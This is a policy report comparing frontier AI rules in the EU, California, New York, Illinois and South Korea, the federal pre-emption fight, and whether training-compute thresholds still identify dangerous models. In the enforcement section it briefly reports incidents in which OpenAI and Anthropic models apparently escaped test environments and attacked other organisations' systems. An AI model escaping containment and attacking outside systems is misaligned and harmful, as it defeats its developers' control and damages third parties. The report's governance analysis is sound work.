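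### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Once a signatory has identified a risk, it must analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code requires signatories to have a written framework for doing this and to complete the full process at least once before release.

To assess the risk of cyber offence, for example, the provider first writes scenarios, such as one in which a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and attacks many hospitals at once. It gathers information that does not depend on its own model, including records of past attacks and the abilities of competing models. Then it tests the model, and some of this testing must be open-ended because fixed tasks are bad at revealing unexpected behaviour. Using the results, the provider works out how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be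 a figure or a label such as "moderate".

To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the provider compares the model with "systemic risk tiers" defined in its framework. The tiers must describe levels of capability, be measurable and include at least one level that the model has not reached. Providers must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but can use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

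In the cyber example, the provider might define a high tier as the ability to break into at least 40% of a set of well-defended test networks without human help. A model that breaks into 32% has not reached the tier, but the Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's ability, models can improve after the assessment and users can get around safeguards. If the provider thinks better tools could raise the score by ten percentage points, to 42%, it should apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for the high tier.

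The provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever steps are needed, which can mean withholding the model, restricting access to it or withdrawing it from the market. It adds safeguards, then identifies and analyses the risks again and decides whether they are now acceptable.

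The provider itself decides whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code does not set a common level of acceptable risk, so two companies with equally capable models could define their risk tiers differently and reach opposite conclusions while both followed the required steps. Before release, each provider must justify its decision in a Model Report, explaining why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold and how it decided to proceed. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can examine some of the evidence directly.

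The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. It normally receives the report by the time of release, but a provider acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim one without delay. This is quite different from licensing a new medicine, because the model may already be in use by the time the regulator can read and challenge the company's reasoning.

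Providers must revisit the assessment when something undermines it, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in the model's abilities. They must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. In the framework, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of their existing models, which gives the AI Office some warning.

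A signatory can reduce its assessment work by relying on an earlier "safe reference model" if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different scenarios and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A model already on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Any mistake in assuming the older model was safe then carries over to the assessment of the new one.

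Under the other shortcut, signatories do not have to apply the Code's security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption applies only to the Code's commitment, and Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk.

### What the Commission can do to enforce the rules

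The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities supervise many of the products built with those models.

The AI Office's mildest formal power is to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline for the reply and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on the companies' results.

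Fines are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

Some models are not yet subject to these powers. A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into compliance. The Commission can therefore already act on a company's newer model while an older one is still in its transition period.

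The AI Office also relies on outsiders to report problems. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of an infringement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

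Within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission used them to send formal requests for information in late August 2026. The requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mondaq reports that a separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. MLex and Arab 48 give the same total but link it to safety measures as well, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

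In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Those incidents raise the question of whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, gives this view some support because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

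Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave reporters a different reading. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This would give the Commission authority over an escape after it has happened, but not clearly over the precautions that might have prevented it. The Code goes further for its signatories, who commit to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Companies may well challenge the official's reading in court.

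Responding to industry warnings that AI might one day wipe out humanity, Virkkunen said that such talk could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Code already requires signatories to hold back a model of their own if they honestly conclude that it is very dangerous.

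Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' replies.

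## Where do California, New York and other jurisdictions draw the line?

The EU puts the same duties on every provider whose model poses systemic risk, however small the company is. California and New York test for both compute and revenue. A company that passes the 10^26 compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and has a short list of duties. If its group revenue is also above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more.

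### What each group has to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A company could copy most of this from its product page. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

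A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

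The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer could therefore satisfy the law with a framework that has weak tests, and one with a strict framework could break the law by not following it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

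Some of the risk arises before a model is released, when the developer's own staff use it. California and New York require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. Current guidance in New York sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review.

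New York also requires registration. Under the amended RAISE Act, which the New York State Legislature passed in March 2026, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. This is less than a licence because nobody has to approve the company's models.

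New York's regulator is DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that the registration portal opened in November and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it.

The main penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to register or for filing false information. A smaller frontier developer that hides a fatal incident would break the law in either state, but could not be fined for it under either state's main penalty clause.

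The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, while the EU's maximum is never below 3% of turnover. Both states considered larger fines. The California committee records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while narrowing the bill to meet opposition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, along with a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act has lower fines and no such ban.

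California's whistleblower protections cover more models than its other rules do. They apply to any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee could warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk from one of these smaller models, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving it. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

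### What counts as a catastrophe

New York's statute uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control. The statute requires both this level of harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists the number of victims and the kinds of conduct as alternatives.

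These conditions exclude some very large harms. If a model contributed to ten deaths in each of 20 unrelated incidents, 200 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. The condition on human oversight matters even more. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that did $2 billion of damage to a country's hospitals, the clause on cyberattacks would not apply because people supervised the attack, and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, treats a model that enables people to carry out sophisticated attacks as a cyber-offence risk that every signatory must assess.

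The states also exclude declines in share value, lawful federal government activity, and information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. But the definition covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a developer cannot ignore a risk just because it has not released the model.

The EU and state definitions treat harm to fundamental rights differently. Suppose thousands of employers use the same frontier model to screen job applications, and it systematically rejects applicants from one ethnic group. This is not a catastrophic risk in California or New York, because it causes no deaths, injuries or property damage of the required kind and involves none of the three kinds of conduct. In the EU, a provider that follows the Code must at least consider discrimination when it searches for systemic risks.

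The EU and state rules differ more on manipulation. A model that quietly shifted the political views of millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under the EU's Code. The state definitions would cover manipulation only if it led to one of the listed harms. For example, they would cover a model that acted without supervision and tricked people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, because the listed crimes include "theft by false pretense".

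The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) defends the narrow scope, arguing that laws on frontier models should cover exceptional capabilities and leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to other laws. Colorado and California, for example, have rules on automated decisions that apply to how people use a system rather than how a company built it. New York signed a law in October 2026 that restricts emotionally manipulative chatbot responses to minors. This division makes sense for the hiring example, where an employer makes the decision. It works less well for mass political persuasion, which may involve no employer, lender or other business that those laws regulate.

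### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive law on frontier models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law uses the same compute and revenue tests as California and New York, and imposes much the same duties. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the damage threshold as $1 million. This is probably an error, since the Center for Data Innovation says all three states' laws target billion-dollar damage.

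Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. The company publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The audit gives Illinois a routine way to discover violations, while California's Attorney General may have to rely on a whistleblower, an incident or the company's own documents.

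TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. This concern is fair when a framework contains vague commitments, such as applying "appropriate" safeguards, but a company can reduce the problem by making its framework more precise. The audit also does not raise low standards, because a company with a weak framework could pass every year. California's legislators planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the idea.

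The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027, but the most important duties, the framework and audit requirements, start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the whistleblower duties begin in 2027, while the National Law Review says 2028. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and repeat violations have a separate maximum penalty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

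Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI endorsed it too and, on the day it passed the House, published a voluntary governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The laws apply to companies based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, so a developer could avoid them only by withdrawing from three very large markets.

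Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 despite an industry request for a veto. The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes the state's approach to frontier developers as narrower than the others, focusing on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks. Employees may therefore be better able to raise concerns, but the state has not copied the system of published frameworks and outside audits.

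Utah nearly adopted a version of California's law. HB 286 had the same compute threshold and a similar revenue test, and would also have required child protection plans for some popular chatbots. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter to the state Senate's majority leader. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

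### South Korea, and countries with no threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 places safety duties on developers of AI systems above a compute threshold, which a presidential decree set at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and that its risks have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. In the EU, passing the threshold is enough to create a presumption of risk, whereas a Korean system must also meet these other conditions before the duties apply.

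A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company that neglects these duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Korea's law mentions fundamental rights, which the American states' laws do not, but its penalties are far weaker than theirs.

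| | Compute threshold | Size test | Risk covered | Authority | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25, or designation | None | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed conduct | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
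| New York | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | DIGIT; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Same as California | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage | Emergency management agency; Attorney General | Civil penalty, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| South Korea | 10^26, plus two conditions | None | Broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after ignoring an order |

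Several major jurisdictions do not use a compute threshold. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research, and companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines under it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment regardless of its size. Britain relies on voluntary arrangements for frontier models. Under the US federal government's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered.

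### Is revenue the right measure?

SB 53's findings give the official reason for the revenue test, which is that the legislature wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Writing a framework, testing against it and reporting every quarter takes specialist staff, which a large company can easily afford. Revenue is also easy to use in a law because a company knows last year's figure before it has to comply, and accountants have long-established ways of checking it. Methods for checking training compute are not yet as well established.

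The choice of a $500 million revenue threshold had more to do with politics than with evidence about risk. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and the California committee lists the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The law's findings don't explain why a developer with $400 million in revenue needs less supervision than one with $600 million.

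California's revenue test gives the lightest duties to a group of developers that may need close attention. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has paid for an enormous amount of computing, and if its revenue is still below $500 million, the money probably came from investors. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion, spends $2 billion on training and earns $40 million from its first customers. It has to publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework and faces no fine under California's main penalty clause.

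A rich company cannot avoid the stricter duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary, because the law adds together the revenue of all companies under common control. It does not count the revenue of an investor that owns a large stake without having control, so a start-up with a very wealthy backer can still fall below the line. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would have only the lighter duties until January 2029.

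New York's original bill had a different size test, covering companies that spent at least $100 million on compute. Spending fits the law's purpose better than revenue because it shows that a company can build advanced models, even if nobody is buying them. But spending is harder for outsiders to check, and as computing gets cheaper, a company could train an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. New York's legislature replaced the test with California's revenue threshold, so both states now use the same size test.

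California could still revise the revenue test. Each year, its Department of Technology must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A start-up with billions in the bank is well resourced whatever its revenue, so the department could recommend counting investment as well as revenue.

### Can the federal government override the states?

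Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal law that replaces or conflicts with them. Its first big attempt on AI failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws without a new statute, through Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later attempts, including a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July 2026 that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules.

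The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. No court had settled the matter by the end of November 2026. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, pressure on the states led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or abandon AI legislation, but it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

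The debate has since moved back to Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Under the bill, states could not add significant new requirements of their own on reporting incidents, outside audits or disclosing risks, which make up most of what the state frontier laws cover.

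Trahan changed direction on 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses in the midterm elections. Her revised outline would make the federal law a minimum, overriding only weaker state rules. If the federal law required no annual audits, for instance, Illinois could keep its own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite reporting by Politico that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter, which is difficult if, for example, a state law covers more kinds of incident than the federal law but gives companies longer to report them.

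Industry groups want a single national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, also warned at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state definitions are especially costly for smaller businesses. His argument is stronger against the many state laws on chatbots and age verification than against the frontier laws, which share their main definitions and put their heaviest duties on companies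 with over $500 million in revenue.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but states should keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. He objected to a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

California, New York and Illinois have each prepared for a federal law by letting a state agency recognise federal requirements at least as strict as the state's own, so that a company can comply with those instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. The firm suggests that these clauses could make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly pre-empts the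 state laws.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three laws, and Trahan has not released the full text of her revised bill. The president favours light regulation and could veto any bill the new Congress passes, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

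## Does training compute still identify the dangerous models?

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the models trained with the most computation are the most likely to be dangerous. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Critics of the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 complain that it will soon cover too many models.

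### The case for compute

A developer that trains a larger model on more data, using the same methods, usually gets a better model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much better. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family shared the same training methods and differed in how much compute they used. Within a family, capability followed this formula:

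capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In the formula, k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points, which is roughly 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Compute is therefore a good guide to which models will be the most capable among those built at about the same time and in similar ways, and regulators can use it before there is a finished model to test.

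Large training runs are also expensive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, without counting salaries or failed experiments. Few universities or new start-ups could pay that, so a threshold at this level spares them without an explicit exemption. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

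The biggest training runs strain even the richest companies' supply of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips. In 2025, such a run would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, leaving too few for experiments and for serving customers.

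All of this supports using compute to compare models from the same period. But a threshold set by statute may stay in force for years while b in the formula keeps rising.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Among the most capable models, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.297 a year. Since k is 0.168, the compute needed to reach the same capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Among the models with the most efficient methods at any given time, it fell by a factor of about nine.

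The table shows how much compute a developer would later need to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9× (most efficient methods) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50× (top of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the central rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after about 15 months, so the tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds equals little more than a year of algorithmic progress. After two years, 2.8 × 10^23 operations would be enough to match a model that takes 10^25 today, and the new model would fall well below the EU's threshold.

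The range is so wide because Ho and colleagues had only three model families to estimate k from. Two of them imply yearly savings of four- and fivefold, while the third, LLaMA 3.1, implies twentyfold. They are suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also had to assume that the savings are the same for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check. But a fixed threshold would become outdated even if progress were much slower than they estimate. At threefold a year, half the central estimate, a developer could match the 10^26 model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

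The rate may also change as AI takes on more of the research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up research there. Outsiders cannot easily check its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

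### Computation that no threshold counts

Running a finished model, known as inference, also uses computation. Developers and users can often get better results by allowing more computation at this stage. The model can reason for longer before it answers, make many attempts and keep the best one, or work for hours as an agent that uses tools and checks its own results. None of this changes the model's weights, so it does not add to the training compute.

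A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If the model generates 10 million tokens while trying to break into a company's network, it uses 4 × 10^18 operations, or 20,000 times as many. It may succeed at something it could not have done in 500 tokens, but its training compute is the same, so its position relative to the threshold does not change.

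Models trained to reason at length have overtaken larger ones. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 at its high reasoning setting, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, which relied much more on a huge pretraining run. GPT-5 scored higher still, although Epoch AI believes it took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which does count as training, but these scores don't separate its effect from that of longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning is also largely how developers teach a model to use the extra time well.

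Lawmakers would struggle to add inference to the count. A developer does not know in advance how much computation its customers will use, and if it lets people download the weights, it may never find out. Total inference would also measure a model's popularity. The 200-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 operations after generating 25 trillion tokens, even if people used it only for homework and recipes.

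A more promising approach is to test the model with as much inference as a determined attacker could afford, and treat the result as the model's true ability. The EU can partly take this into account because the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate it. California's definition of a frontier model depends only on training compute.

### The Claude models below 10^26

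The clearest evidence against relying on the 10^26 threshold comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. He argued that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

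*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. The developer would still need enormous amounts of compute, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

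In a note that Willison (2025) posted in March, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were still below 10^26 FLOP.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. The disclosure would mean much less without them, because the state laws count a developer's later training as well as pretraining. With them, the figure covers the main items in the states' count. It is unclear whether Anthropic also included the private synthetic data that the EU counts, so some models' totals may be higher under the EU's method.

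"Most" also allows for exceptions. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably could have too. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered that guess after the disclosure, so even an informed outsider's estimate can evidently put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

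#### What it means in California

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has an older model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and a newer, equally capable one that took 6 × 10^25. The older model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework. If the older model escapes the company's control and causes a death, SB 53 requires the company to report it within 15 days, but if the newer model does the same, the law only encourages a report.

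A company that had used efficient methods from the start would have even fewer duties. If it never trained or set out to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer at all. It would not have to publish a framework or a transparency report, or report any incident to the state, even if it had the best model and $50 billion in revenue. Such a company could exist if Kaplan's prediction is right.

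According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had already left one incident outside the rules. The incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

#### What it means in the EU

The EU presumes that the same model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, poses systemic risk, so its provider must assess the risks and report serious incidents. Many of Anthropic's models are probably in this position. McCandlish expects that lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that at least some of them were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Others may have used fewer than 10^25.

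| Training compute of a model that matches the best available | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 6 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 8 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | No presumption, but its capabilities can still bring it under the rules |

The EU has an advantage partly because its compute threshold is lower and partly because the threshold is only a presumption. California made its threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, so no official can add a model that falls below it.

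The evidence better supports a presumption that models trained with a lot of compute need close scrutiny. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 is very likely to be highly capable. But models trained with less compute can also need scrutiny, because Anthropic has shown that a model can be among the best in the world with less than a third of that amount.

Anthropic wants a lower threshold. McCandlish says the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

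### Does 10^25 catch too many models?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress, that would treat models above that level as frontier systems. He posted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he added that the leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that compliance costs would fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge.

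The hundredfold gap is not accurate for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. It may be accurate for other companies' largest models. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If a run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million today and the price of computing halves, the same run will cost $7 million, and more start-ups will be able to afford one. A test based on developer size could protect them, which is presumably why Anthropic's recommendation is limited to large developers. Whether it would depends on how the bill defines "large".

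Small companies have more reason to worry in the EU, where the systemic-risk rules have no size test. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Its guidance still describes the figure as under review.

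Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models are above either threshold. Developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so any public count relies on estimates, and Anthropic says people have usually overestimated its training compute. A count of models is also a poor guide to how many companies have to comply, because one company may release several.

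Critics who say a 10^25 FLOP threshold catches too many models and critics who say a 10^26 FLOP threshold misses dangerous ones can both be right. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute and stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

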